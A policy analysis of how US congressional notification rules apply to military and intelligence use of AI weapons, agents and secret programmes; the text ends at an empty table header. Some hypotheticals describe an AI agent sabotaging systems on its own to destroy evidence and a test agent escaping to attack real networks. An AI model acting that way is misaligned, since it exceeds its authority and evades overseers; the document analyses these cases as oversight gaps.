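The War Powers Resolution is the only rule in the table with a deadline for ending an operation. The President must report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. He must end the operation within 60 days of the date when the report was submitted or due, unless Congress has declared war, authorised the operation or extended the deadline. He can take up to 30 more days if the forces need the time to withdraw safely. The 60-day limit also doesn't apply if Congress cannot meet because of an attack on the United States.

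The War Powers Resolution requires the President to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, though he decides when consultation is possible. This is the closest these rules come to requiring prior notice of a military operation.

Using an AI system in a cyber operation usually would not start the clock. In section 394, Congress affirmed that the military may conduct cyber operations "short of hostilities", and "hostilities" is the term the Resolution uses. A cyberattack that blew up a refinery would be harder to describe that way, but the Resolution is about sending in armed forces, and an officer who directs an AI agent from a desk in Maryland has not been sent in.

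In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air operations over Libya were not "hostilities" under the Resolution, and so were not subject to the 60-day limit, partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties. Many members of Congress disagreed. A President could make a stronger version of this argument about a campaign by drones that fly and choose targets by themselves, because it would put even fewer Americans at risk.

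Even when the President reports, he has to explain the conflict but doesn't have to describe the weapons, so he could meet the requirement without mentioning AI. One report can cover months of fighting, with an update due at least every six months.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets policy for weapons with autonomous and semi-autonomous functions. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

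Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the current version, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it sets requirements for developing weapons but does not prohibit any particular one. The best-known requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Basumallik and colleagues, citing an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, explain that this doesn't require a person to control each shot. An officer could assess an area and decide to release a weapon there, and the weapon could then operate by itself.

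The directive normally requires approval from three senior officials before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, and from three before it is deployed. Two of them, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, take part both times. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress could have asked for notice at either approval stage, before a weapon's first use, but it chose later points for all three of its reporting duties.

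The directive also does not apply to cyber tools, because other policies cover them, as Horowitz confirmed in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). An AI agent that attacks foreign networks entirely on its own would therefore trigger none of the three duties.

Targeting software is a less clear case. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon in its own right, and that the definition should be updated to include it. If the Pentagon treats such software as only supporting a human decision, the committees may receive no notice under these rules, even if the human rarely disagrees with it.

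**Changes to the directive.** The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. In NSPM-11, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. A revision issued that day could have been in force for 30 days before the committees were briefed on 3 October.

The duty is also tied to a single document, and the Pentagon can change its approach to autonomy through other documents. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In April the military made an unannounced revision to its doctrine on choosing targets. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by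 NDTV, quotes a passage in the new text about future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The new passage in the doctrine concerns the future, but it could matter as much as an amendment to the directive. Unlike an amendment, a change to the doctrine does not trigger the 30-day reporting deadline.

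**Annual reports.** The act for 2025 requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those that received a waiver. Of the three duties, only this one covers weapons that pass the normal review. If the Pentagon approved and deployed such a weapon just after sending a report, it could go almost a year before having to report it.

**Waivers.** The newest duty, section 1061 of the act for 2026, has the most detailed requirements. The Pentagon must give its reasons for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology and estimate how long the waiver will last. The notice must be unclassified, but can have a classified annex. The committees should therefore hear within 30 days about a weapon that skipped the review, but may wait much longer to hear about one that passed. That is sensible if a waiver is a sign of danger, but it gives the committees little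 chance to question an ordinary approval.

Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to send another notice if a waiver lasts longer than estimated, and that an old waiver might not appear in later annual reports. A temporary waiver could then continue for years after the only notice about it.

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth directed the department to prepare a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the President could establish the command under existing law and, here too, notify Congress afterwards, within 60 days. In this case, though, senators would have some influence, because they would have to confirm the four-star commander and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

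### A weapon that fires fifty times a day

Most of these rules treat an operation as a distinct event, like a raid, with a commander who orders it and a time when it ends. AI systems can act far more often. For example, an autonomous gun that protects an overseas base from small drones might fire 50 times a day. Suppose the Deputy Secretary signs a waiver for the gun on 1 March, and the base starts using it that afternoon.

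The waiver notice is due by 31 March, by which time the gun may have fired 1,500 times. The committees would learn from the notice what the gun is, why the review was waived and how long the waiver should last, but not necessarily how often the gun had fired or whether it had ever hit the wrong target. The annual report would confirm that the gun was in use but, as Basumallik and colleagues describe the duty, need not include a record of individual shots.

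Section 130f could produce far more notices. Each shot is arguably an operation in self-defence, which would mean 50 nearly identical notices a day. The Pentagon could more plausibly treat the whole deployment as one operation. But the 48-hour deadline runs from the operation, so it might never begin if the deployment never ends. The section doesn't define "operation", so the answer may depend on the reporting procedures that the Secretary writes. The committees receive those procedures and should check how he counts operations.

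Whether the committees receive notice of a cyber agent's intrusions within 48 hours could depend on whether planners assess the risk of each intrusion or of the whole campaign. If the agent made 50 small intrusions a day into one country's networks, planners might rate each as unlikely to provoke retaliation, though 4,500 of them in a quarter could well do so. Section 395 would probably cover the campaign if planners rated it as a whole. If they rated each intrusion separately, the committees might not be told of any until the quarterly briefing, for which the Pentagon must supply a classified "placemat" summarising the operations.

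None of these rules requires the Pentagon to identify the model, or to report error rates or how often an operator overruled the system, though members could ask for those figures. If a contractor replaced the gun's software in June, the weapon might choose its targets quite differently under the same waiver, and the committees would still be relying on a description from March.

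## What notice is due for a secret programme that has not yet been used?

Most of Congress's rules for secret programmes require notice before the programme starts. These rules apply to special access programmes, which limit who may know about them more tightly than their classification alone requires, and to controlled access programmes, the intelligence agencies' counterpart. The separate rules on covert actions and military operations don't apply to an AI model until somebody uses it, because training or buying a model is neither of those activities.

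| Who runs the programme | Who must hear first | Wait after notice | Way round the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, special access (section 119) | Defence committees | 30 days | None in the text |
| Pentagon, lighter access limits (section 119a) | Defence committees | 30 days | Emergency start, with notice within 10 days |
| Intelligence agency, controlled access (section 3091a) | Intelligence and appropriations committees, party leaders | None | Not needed |
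| National Nuclear Security Administration (section 2426) | Defence committees | 30 days | Waiver, with details to chairs and ranking members |
| Other departments (section 3348) | Party leaders, the department's own committees and two general oversight committees | 30 days | None in the text |
| Any other part of government (section 3348a) | Party leaders | 30 days | None in the text |

All these rules depend on how the government protects a project, not on how powerful the technology is. If the Pentagon trained a frontier model under ordinary top secret controls, it would not have to give any of these notices.

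### Special access programmes

Suppose the Pentagon wants to create a special access programme to train a model on classified war plans so that the model can design air campaigns. Under section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the programme can't start until 30 days after the defence committees receive notice, so if they receive it on 1 March, the programme must wait until the end of the month. Members could use the time to ask for changes, though 30 days is rarely long enough to pass a law.

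Section 119 doesn't list what this notice must contain, but it requires two annual reports. In the first, due by 1 February, the Secretary of Defense justifies each new programme's special status, estimates its total cost and identifies similar programmes or technologies. In the second, due by 1 March, the Secretary describes every special access programme in the President's budget, including its milestones, past costs and forecast costs for the current year and the next five. Computing is a large part of the cost of training a model, so a sharp rise in forecast costs could alert members to plans for a much bigger model.

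However, according to an editors' note in the Code, a 2016 law ended the requirement to send both reports, effective at the end of 2021. The Pentagon could still send them voluntarily. If the note is right, the only notice section 119 still guarantees for a programme that stays secret and keeps its classification is the one before it starts. The Secretary must also tell the committees promptly if he changes the criteria for special access, so a new policy of keeping AI projects out of that category would require notice.

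The Secretary can leave information out of the reports if including it would "adversely affect the national security". He must decide this case by case, and give the missing details and his reasons to the chair and ranking member of each defence committee. Officials call a programme handled this way a waived programme. Section 119 counts the two defence appropriations subcommittees separately from their full committees, so at most 12 people would receive the details. One recent proposal would forbid such waivers for AI.

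This waiver covers only the contents of reports, so on a plain reading the Pentagon must still notify the committees of a waived programme and wait 30 days. But the section doesn't define what counts as notifying a committee. If the Pentagon decided that privately telling the chair and ranking member was enough, the other members might not know that the 30 days had begun.

In 2021, Congress barred the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, from doing anything that limits the defence committees' access to classified programmes within the committees' jurisdiction. This safeguard appears in the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*. However, Congress left the waiver in place and did not explain how the two provisions interact.

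The "alternative measures" in that title are extra access limits for projects that don't have full special access status. The Secretary may start such a project immediately if waiting would cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. The Secretary must also report on these projects every year, and the Code has no note ending that duty. The law may therefore now require more regular reporting on the Pentagon's less restricted programmes than on its most secret ones.

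### Controlled access programmes

The intelligence agencies' rules are newer. Congress passed them in 2022 and tightened them in December 2024. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* bars an agency head from establishing a controlled access programme before giving notice of it. There is no waiting period, so the CIA could give notice and start training a model the same day.

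In other ways this rule is stricter than the Pentagon's. It applies to each new compartment and subcompartment, the smaller sealed-off parts of a programme, and it has no waiver. Agencies also may not spend money from the national intelligence budget on anything established since 23 December 2024 until they have given notice.

An agency must also give notice before it transfers a "capability" out of a programme, unless it is dealing with an urgent counterintelligence problem or needs to keep access during a reorganisation. An agency that had built a model to find submarines in satellite images, for example, would have to tell Congress before handing the model to a Pentagon programme. But the section doesn't define "transfer", so an agency that shared a copy and kept the original might claim that it had transferred nothing, though that would defeat much of the rule's purpose.

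Once a programme is running, the Director of National Intelligence must brief the committees and party leaders on it at least twice a year, and whenever one of them asks. Each agency must also send an annual report listing its active and closed compartments and subcompartments. The list could consist of code words, so members might have to ask which compartments involve AI.

### A model trained at a national laboratory

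Los Alamos, which already runs frontier models, belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. If the NNSA set up a special access programme to train a model there, the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs* would require notice to the defence committees and the usual 30-day wait.

The NNSA's head can waive this requirement if he decides that following it would adversely affect national security. He must then give the details and his reasons to the chairs and ranking members, but the section sets no deadline. Congress explicitly allowed this waiting period to be waived, which supports the view that the Pentagon cannot waive the one in section 119.

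Other Energy Department laboratories, such as Argonne and Oak Ridge, are outside the NNSA. A special access programme there would generally come under section 3348 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which covers departments that have no rule of their own. Under that section, the department cannot waive the 30 days. It can leave sensitive information out of its annual reports, but must then give that information to the same committees. The section would also apply to the Commerce Department if it made its testing of unreleased models a special access programme.

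In 2022 Congress added a rule for secret programmes that no other rule covers, including those set up at the President's direction. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* requires notice to the four party leaders, followed by the 30-day wait, and bars spending until they have received a briefing. The rule would probably cover a secret AI project run from the White House. The party leaders would have to judge the project without the committees' specialist staff, unless the administration agreed to include those staff.

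### "Fully and currently informed"

The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* require the President to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant activities that are only planned. This general duty applies whether or not a project has special access limits. Congress had earlier used the phrase for its atomic energy committee.

Section 3092 of the U.S. Code places a similar duty on the heads of agencies. The duty covers work that others do on an agency's behalf, so the NSA could not avoid it by paying a contractor to train the model. A report of an anticipated activity must be in writing, give the relevant facts and explain why the activity is significant.

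Neither section settles whether building or buying a tool is an "intelligence activity". Training a model on intercepted phone calls should count, because the agency would be using intelligence to produce more intelligence, but buying a writing assistant for the personnel office should not. The hard case is a general-purpose model that an agency buys for office work but analysts later use to assess foreign weapons.

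Agencies judge significance under standards set by the Director of National Intelligence. An agency would find it difficult to call a $500 million training run insignificant, but it could easily say that of a trial with 200 analysts, even if it already hoped to give the model to all its staff.

The qualification for protecting sources and methods applies here too, but agencies cannot withhold information from the committees on the grounds that sharing it would be an unauthorised disclosure. The most sensible reading is that the qualification lets an agency take care over how it tells the committees, and perhaps over how much detail it gives.

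The President must also ensure that the committees are told promptly about any illegal intelligence activity. If an agency trained a model on Americans' messages that it had no right to keep, the committees should be told even if nobody had used the model yet.

None of this helps the defence committees, because the general duty is to inform only the intelligence committees. For a purely military model, members must rely on the programme rules, specific reports and the budget.

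### What the budget reveals

Congress approves most of the money for secret programmes each year. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* describes a classified annex in which the two intelligence committees set out their decisions. The annex contains a schedule of the amounts that agencies may spend, and this schedule has the status of law. Under the House Intelligence Committee's version of the bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the schedule also goes to the appropriations committees and to the President, who generally may not publish it.

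The budget can give Congress early notice if an agency plans ahead. The President's request is normally due in early February for a financial year that starts on 1 October, so members could see a planned training run almost eight months before the money for it became available. But if an agency started the work in April 2027 with money it already had, the project might not appear in a request until February 2028.

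An agency that wants to move money from one approved purpose to another must follow reprogramming procedures, which usually involve telling the committees about larger moves. If an agency asked to move $300 million from a satellite project to buy AI chips, members might first learn of the plan from that request. The agency might not need to make a request, though, if it already had a budget line as broad as "data processing".

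Cost is also a poor guide to what a model can do. An agency can adapt a commercial model to its own secret data for much less than the cost of training one from scratch, and the result might still change how the agency works. The House bill had a section on guidance about the "novel and significant expenditures" that the CIA must report under a 1949 law. A first purchase of a frontier model would be novel, but might be too cheap to seem significant.

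### Models without a programme of their own

The easiest way to avoid a new notice is to put the model inside an existing programme. Under section 119, the 30-day wait applies to starting a programme, and the report on new programmes covers only those the Pentagon has not reported before. If the air campaign model were added to a mission-planning programme that the committees had known about since 2019, the Pentagon would not have to notify them again.

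An intelligence agency would have to give notice if it created a subcompartment for the model, but not if it added the model to an existing one. The Director of National Intelligence must certify each year whether any "substantial modification" of a controlled access programme is justified. This certification could bring a new model to the committees' attention if the agency considered it a substantial modification rather than a software upgrade.

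There is a fair case for not requiring notice of such changes. Secret programmes replace their equipment and software constantly, and members would struggle to pick out the important notices if they received one for every change. But a frontier model can give a programme abilities that it didn't have when Congress agreed to it, which is rarely true of a new radio or database.

An agency can also buy a model as a service. The company trains and updates the model, and the agency pays for access on a classified network, perhaps from its ordinary cloud computing budget. Putting a model on such a network does not create a special access programme. The company could replace the model three times in a year under the same contract and at the same price, with no change in the budget.

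Section 6602 of the 2026 intelligence act partly addresses this for the intelligence agencies. It requires each agency to track and evaluate the AI it buys as well as the AI it builds. The Senate and House intelligence committees said this should at least include documenting the source of training data where that is readily available, testing systems continually, and setting conditions for retraining or retiring them. As they describe it, the act does not require agencies to send these records to Congress automatically, and the committees do not call for that either. But either committee can demand information about intelligence activities under section 3092, and would now know which records to ask for.

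### The 500-user threshold

Under section 1533 of the defence act for 2026, a team led by the Pentagon's chief AI office must write a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027, and the department must assess its "major" systems by January 2028. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Pentagon must also brief the defence committees within 30 days of reaching the section's main milestones. These briefings concern the team's progress, so the Pentagon could give them without mentioning a particular secret model.

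The air campaign model could be exempt from assessment under this rule at every stage, even if it came to shape every American air strike. During training it would be exempt because it was still in development. If 60 planners then began to use it for real operations, it would still be exempt, because a system needs 500 yearly users to count as "major".

The number of users is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is, especially when one officer can direct hundreds of AI agents and presumably still counts as one user. But Congress needed some threshold, and users are easier to count than risks. A threshold also reasonably spares the department from assessing every prototype that a laboratory tries for a week. Basumallik and colleagues argue that the excluded systems may include some of the Pentagon's most powerful ones, and that Congress should ask how the department will assess them.

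Section 1533 suggests a better test. The team must set levels of assessment according to the risk of a model's "ultimate use", a term the act doesn't define. If Congress used that standard to decide which systems to cover, a model that planned air strikes would be covered no matter how few people used it.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Section 1535 of the same act created the AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare the Pentagon for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The committee is made up of senior Pentagon officials and led by the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

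Their report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027. It must forecast how the technology will develop, analyse how it would affect military operations, and set out a policy for evaluating and governing it, with safeguards to keep people making the appropriate decisions. It must also cover what America's adversaries are likely to do. Under these requirements, as Basumallik and colleagues describe them, the officials do not have to list the department's current secret projects. Members could still use the report to ask whether any existing programme comes close to the systems it forecasts.

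The report may contain little detail. The officials need to meet only once every three months, and Congress gave them no dedicated staff or budget. They were supposed to begin by 1 April 2026, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that the group existed. The Pentagon didn't have to announce the group, so it may exist anyway. Senator Jim Banks asked in March for a briefing on the plans.

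Congress has had trouble with this kind of requirement before. It ordered the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon in its 2025 intelligence act to set up a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. The Senate and House intelligence committees later complained that the group still did not exist and that the agencies had been unresponsive to repeated inquiries.

Unless Congress extends it, the steering committee will close on 31 December 2027, the day before the Pentagon's deadline for assessing its major AI systems. The officials who wrote the policy on advanced AI would then no longer be meeting as a group when the full results are due.

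## Which rule applies when one AI system serves both intelligence agencies and the military?

The rule depends on who commands an operation and what it is for, not on which AI system carries it out. If the CIA uses an AI agent to sabotage a foreign computer, the President must normally tell the intelligence committees before the agent starts. If the military uses the same agent for the same sabotage, the Pentagon reports to the defence committees, and can do so up to 48 hours afterwards or, in some cases, at the next quarterly briefing. An administration that can choose which legal category an operation falls under can therefore choose which members of Congress are told about it and when.

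Whether an activity counts as covert action often depends on a single exception in the U.S. Code, which excludes "traditional diplomatic or military activities or routine support to such activities". The Code doesn't define "traditional", and the word is an awkward fit for an AI agent.

### A test outside the statute

Congress explained the exception in committee reports instead. *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate* (Chesney 2012) traces how the explanation changed. In 1990 the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote that the exception covered almost every use of uniformed forces, but it assumed that the United States would acknowledge its role. That made the exception useless, because an acknowledged operation is not covert. The Pentagon objected because it was worried about its deception operations, some of its peacetime psychological operations and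 its secret preparations for possible missions.

Negotiators then rewrote the explanation twice and left the list of exceptions in the bill alone. Under the version that Congress and the White House accepted in 1991, a secret military operation is exempt from the covert action rules if it meets three conditions:

- a US military commander directs it, and military personnel carry it out
- hostilities are under way or anticipated
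- the American role in the overall operation is apparent, or the government will acknowledge it

Hostilities count as "anticipated" only if the President or the Secretary of Defense has approved both the secret operation and "operational planning" for hostilities. Chesney points out that this is a weak limit, because the military plans for many wars long before any fighting, including some that are unlikely ever to happen. In return, Congress got a guarantee that a regional commander could not approve such an operation alone, but no right to be told about it.

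The executive branch has not always accepted even this test. When President Bush signed the 1991 Act, he implied that he would decide for himself which military activities were covert actions. The Pentagon's lawyers went further in a 2003 memo, writing that the department's clandestine activities "are part of traditional military activities and do not require presidential findings", according to The Washington Times (2003). They also claimed that "by statute" the exception covers almost every use of uniformed forces. The wording about uniformed forces comes from the 1990 Senate report, not the statute, and the lawyers left out the report's limit on it in the passages the newspaper quotes.

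A court is unlikely to correct such a reading. Chesney expects the question to arise only between the executive branch and Congress, where the text's history and later practice will matter most.

The exception can also cover other agencies when they give "routine support" to a military operation. The Senate committee's examples of such support included false documents, safe houses, transport and information. If the CIA lent the military an AI system to plan a rescue team's route through a foreign city, that would probably count as routine support, but the President would need a finding if the system secretly persuaded local officials to help the team, because that would not be routine.

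### Congress widens the exception for cyber operations

By 2010 the CIA and the military were arguing over who should carry out online attacks. Chesney cites press reports that the CIA regarded some of these attacks as covert action, and therefore as its own work, while the military saw them as part of fighting terrorism. Justice Department lawyers drafted an opinion that avoided settling whether attacks outside battle zones were covert action.

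Congress sided with the military on cyber operations in 2018. The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* counts a clandestine military operation in cyberspace as a traditional military activity. The legislators who settled the text, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, complained that doubts about the covert action rules had limited what the Pentagon could propose. Outside areas of active hostilities, it could propose only operations that it could conduct openly from traceable computers. The legislators saw no reason to allow extensive secret activity on land, at sea, in the air and in space but not in cyberspace.

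That is a fair argument for equal treatment, but the text goes further. The President or the Secretary must authorise the operation, which must fit one of three descriptions. It can be part of a military plan approved in anticipation of hostilities "or as directed by the President or the Secretary". It can deter or defend against attacks on American networks and other assets. Or it can support "information related capabilities", a term the section doesn't define. Only the first description mentions hostilities, and its last few words allow the President or the Secretary to direct an operation when none are anticipated. The section also doesn't require the government ever to acknowledge the wider operation.

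If Cyber Command, rather than the CIA, ran the 5,000 fake social media accounts to turn foreign voters against a naval base, its lawyers could argue that no finding was necessary, because Congress listed "information operations" among the permitted activities. In 1990 the Senate committee took the view that a finding was necessary for secret efforts to sway foreign opinion in support of a military operation, and the Congressional Research Service still describes such efforts as subject to the covert action rules. The statute listing information operations would probably prevail for accounts that the military ran online, because it is later and more specific.

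### The bin Laden raid

In May 2011, US Navy SEALs raided a house in Pakistan and killed Osama bin Laden. CIA director Leon Panetta said on television that the raid was a "title 50" operation, meaning an intelligence operation, and that the President had commanded it through him. But he called Vice Admiral William McRaven, the head of Joint Special Operations Command, "the real commander".

The label mattered because an operation under CIA command cannot be a traditional military activity. If McRaven had led the same men on the same mission for the Pentagon, the President might not have needed a finding, because the United States was openly fighting al-Qaeda, though lawyers disagreed about whether that conflict extended to Pakistan.

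Chesney cites press reports suggesting that the military needed Yemen's permission to use force there and the CIA did not. That would have given special forces a reason to work under CIA authority, so the choice of label may have had little to do with Congress.

The law allows this sort of lending. Staff from other agencies can join a covert action if they follow the CIA's rules or their own agency's written rules. The Pentagon must report periodically to the defence committees on the people and equipment it lends to sensitive Title 50 operations. According to Federal Times, Chesney thinks no existing law stops Cyber Command from conducting a Title 50 operation itself, rather than just lending support to one.

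### Are the labels the problem, or the committees?

Chesney considers the raid part of a long convergence between the CIA and the military. The CIA had taken up lethal force, and the military had built its own capacity for spying and secret operations, while the law still assumed that the two did different jobs. He warns that a growing number of very risky operations, including secret killings in countries that have not consented, might escape both the finding requirement and the notice rules.

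His remedy was to notify the Armed Services Committees of unacknowledged military operations outside combat zones. For the most sensitive operations, he proposed a small group modelled on the Gang of Eight, plus the committees' chief lawyers from both parties to give members expert help. A 2003 attempt to send similar notices to the intelligence committees had failed when the Pentagon and the Armed Services Committees resisted.

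Wall (2011), a former senior legal adviser to American special operations forces, thinks that much of this is confusion. In *Demystifying the Title 10-Title 50 Debate*, he argues that the two titles support each other, since the Secretary of Defense has powers under both. He considers an operation military if military commanders control it under the Secretary's order, however much it resembles the CIA's work. Michael Hayden made a similar point in 2006 at his confirmation hearing to lead the CIA, saying that the two kinds of activity may be "indistinguishable to the naked eye", although their orders and legal authority come from different sources.

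Wall blames an "antiquated" committee structure for making ordinary cooperation between agencies look improper. He considers arguments about which agency should do what to be matters of policy and budgets, not law.

Wall is right that sharing a system is not unlawful in itself. The NSA and Cyber Command could use one AI agent on alternate days if each had authority for what it did. But reforming the committees would not solve the timing problem. Even if a single committee oversaw everything, the President would still have to report a covert action beforehand, and the Secretary could still report a military operation afterwards.

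Chesney wanted the Armed Services Committees to get timely notice of military cyber operations with significant effects outside combat zones. Congress has since imposed the 48-hour rule on many of these operations, which narrows the gap he described. But whether Congress is told before an operation still depends on how the operation is labelled.

Malik and colleagues are also right that the same AI operation would reach different overseers depending on which title of the US Code it falls under. Two members of the House Intelligence Committee might hear of a Cyber Command operation only because they also sit on a defence committee, and secrecy rules could stop them from telling the others. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether coordination between the committees is good enough. Congress already requires the Pentagon to brief both the defence and the intelligence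 committees every quarter on its own spying branch, the Defense Clandestine Service.

### One act of sabotage under four labels

Suppose a rival government owns a cluster of 20,000 AI chips. At noon on 1 March, an American AI agent disables the cluster by corrupting the software that controls its cooling.

If the CIA uses the system in a covert action, the President needs a finding and must normally report it to the intelligence committees before the operation begins. The Pentagon's 48-hour rules exempt covert action, so they would not require anyone to notify the defence committees.

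**A Cyber Command operation** needs no finding if it meets the 2018 definition. An attack on a rival's most valuable computers would surely carry at least a medium risk of retaliation, so the Secretary would have to notify the defence committees by noon on 3 March. The attack would also appear in the quarterly briefing.

If the NSA sends an AI agent to copy a model's files and the agent damages the cooling software by mistake, the operation is not covert action, because its main purpose was to gather intelligence. It also falls outside the 48-hour rule for sensitive cyber operations, which requires an intended effect. The intelligence committees should hear of the theft in advance if it is a significant anticipated activity. Under the intelligence agencies' own directive, that can include using a collection technique that differs greatly from earlier ones. If the NSA considered the outage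 significant, it would have to report it separately.

**An accident during a contractor's test.** A company is testing the agent on a simulated network when it reaches the internet and attacks the real cluster, much as agents broke into outside systems during company tests in 2026. If the company was working for an intelligence agency, the agency might have to report the accident as a significant failure. If it was working for Cyber Command, none of these provisions clearly requires notice, because the armed forces did not carry out an operation and nobody intended an effect or used the agent as a weapon.

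| Label | Who is told | When | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA covert action | Intelligence committees, or the Gang of Eight | Before the operation; "in a timely fashion" if the President withholds prior notice | Title 50, section 3093 |
| Cyber Command operation | Defence committees | By noon on 3 March, then at the quarterly briefing | Title 10, sections 395 and 484; also 396 if the agent is an approved weapon |
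| By-product of NSA collection | Intelligence committees | Before, if the planned theft is significant; for the outage, within 14 days of the NSA deciding to report it | Title 50, section 3092, and the agencies' directive |
| Contractor's test for an intelligence agency | Intelligence committees | Within 14 days of the agency deciding that it is a reportable failure | Title 50, section 3092, and the agencies' directive |
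| Contractor's test for Cyber Command | Nobody, under any clear duty | No deadline | None |

The Cyber Command result also depends on who owns the cluster. U.S. Code section 395 covers only effects against countries and terrorist organisations, so if a private company owned the cluster, the Pentagon could argue that the rule did not apply. It would still have to give notice within 48 hours if a military department had approved the agent as a weapon. Otherwise the defence committees might not learn of the attack until the quarterly briefing, even if it had cost a foreign company billions of dollars.

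### When spying turns into sabotage

Some gaps come from the wording of the statutes, and only a new law can close them. Others depend on how government lawyers interpret that wording, so a new administration could close or widen them without announcing it.

The line between collecting intelligence and taking action is mostly a matter of interpretation. Chesney's example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged an Iranian nuclear facility. With small changes, its makers could have used it to send back data about the plant while keeping the option of wrecking the plant later, and neither purpose would clearly have been the "primary" one.

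AI agents make this harder because an operator might switch one from collecting intelligence to sabotage with a single new instruction. If the NSA's agent had been reading files in the cluster since January and officials wanted it to destroy the cooling in March as a covert action, the text clearly requires a presidential finding first. The text is much less clear about how to treat January and February, when the agent was only reading files but could already have destroyed the cooling.

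The agent might also choose sabotage on its own. If the NSA told it to steal files without being caught, it might disable the cluster to destroy the evidence. The statutory definitions depend on what the government intends, so harm that nobody ordered falls outside them. This gap in the text should not last long in practice, because officials who had seen the agent do this repeatedly could hardly call it unintended.

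Military units can also keep their spying from the intelligence committees by calling it "preparation of the environment" for a future operation. The House Intelligence Committee complained in 2009 that the Pentagon used this label for "the slightest nexus of a theoretical, distant military operation". Chesney argues convincingly that the exception for traditional military activities removes only the covert action rules, so the military must still report spying to the intelligence committees. The 48-hour cyber rule supports him, since Congress wrote that it does not alter any requirement under the National Security Act, which contains the duty to inform those committees. The gap therefore comes from a doubtful interpretation of the law.

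The covert action rules also exempt "traditional counterintelligence activities", and the House Intelligence Committee proposed in its 2026 bill to add "disrupt" and "exploit" to the definition of counterintelligence. If the foreign cluster ran AI agents that spied on Americans, officials could then describe disabling it as disrupting a foreign spy. In 1990, though, the Senate committee thought an activity was no longer traditional counterintelligence if it could significantly affect a foreign power beyond the usual aims of such work. The loss of 20,000 chips would seem to be such an effect.

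Research and use can overlap in the same way. An AI agent may learn best from real networks, so its developers might want it to practise on foreign ones. The 48-hour rules have an exemption for exercises, but practice on an unsuspecting country would not qualify. If the agent only broke in, looked around and left, however, there might be no "cyber effect" to report. The intelligence agencies' directive refers to the "deployment" of new techniques, and an agency could say that an agent still in training had not been deployed. Whether that was reasonable would depend on how much of the information collected the agency kept and used.

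### Contractors and preparation for war

The covert action rules deal with contractors fairly well, because agencies must also report covert actions that others carry out on their behalf, but the military rules are weaker. If Cyber Command paid a company to operate the agent against the cluster, and the company's engineers gave it every instruction, the attack would not be a traditional military activity under the 1991 test, because military personnel did not carry it out. The 2018 definition doesn't repeat that condition and requires only a "military activity or military operation" that the President or the Secretary has authorised. Section 395, which requires notice within 48 hours, applies only to operations "carried out by the armed forces". The Pentagon could therefore claim that the attack was a military activity that needed no finding, and that section 395 did not require notice because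 a company carried it out.

The statutes are worded differently, but this leaves the gap only if lawyers read one phrase broadly and the other narrowly. A better reading would treat the company as part of the armed forces' operation for both purposes. Even on the reading most favourable to the Pentagon, the attack should appear in the quarterly briefing. Congress has shown some interest in the subject, and the House's 2026 intelligence bill has a section on the oversight of "vendor support to clandestine activities".

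Preparation for war used to raise mainly a question of interpretation. Chesney notes the irony that the Obama administration's narrow reading of "hostilities" over Libya would also shrink the exception for traditional military activities, although the word need not mean the same thing in both places. A President has an obvious incentive to read it narrowly when it triggers the War Powers Resolution's time limit and broadly when it removes a duty to report to Congress.

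For cyber operations, under the current text, most of this is settled in the Pentagon's favour. Cyber Command could plant an agent in the cluster and leave it there for years in case of war, and the operation would count as a traditional military activity if the Secretary had authorised it as part of an approved plan. The defence committees should hear of it in a quarterly briefing.

The 2018 rule covers only operations in cyberspace. If an AI-guided drone secretly cut the power line to the same cluster, the Pentagon would have to meet the 1991 test by showing that hostilities were under way or anticipated and that the government would acknowledge the wider operation. If it could not, the President would need a finding and would normally have to tell the intelligence committees first, even though the drone might do less damage than a cyberattack that required neither step.

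## What happened in the past when Congress was told early, told narrowly or told late?

Too little is public about secret AI programmes to show what difference telling Congress makes, so the seven cases below come from other secret work. In these cases, some members of Congress helped to shape decisions, some heard about those decisions in meetings they could not discuss, and some found out from the press.

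| Case | Who in Congress knew, and when | What they could do | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
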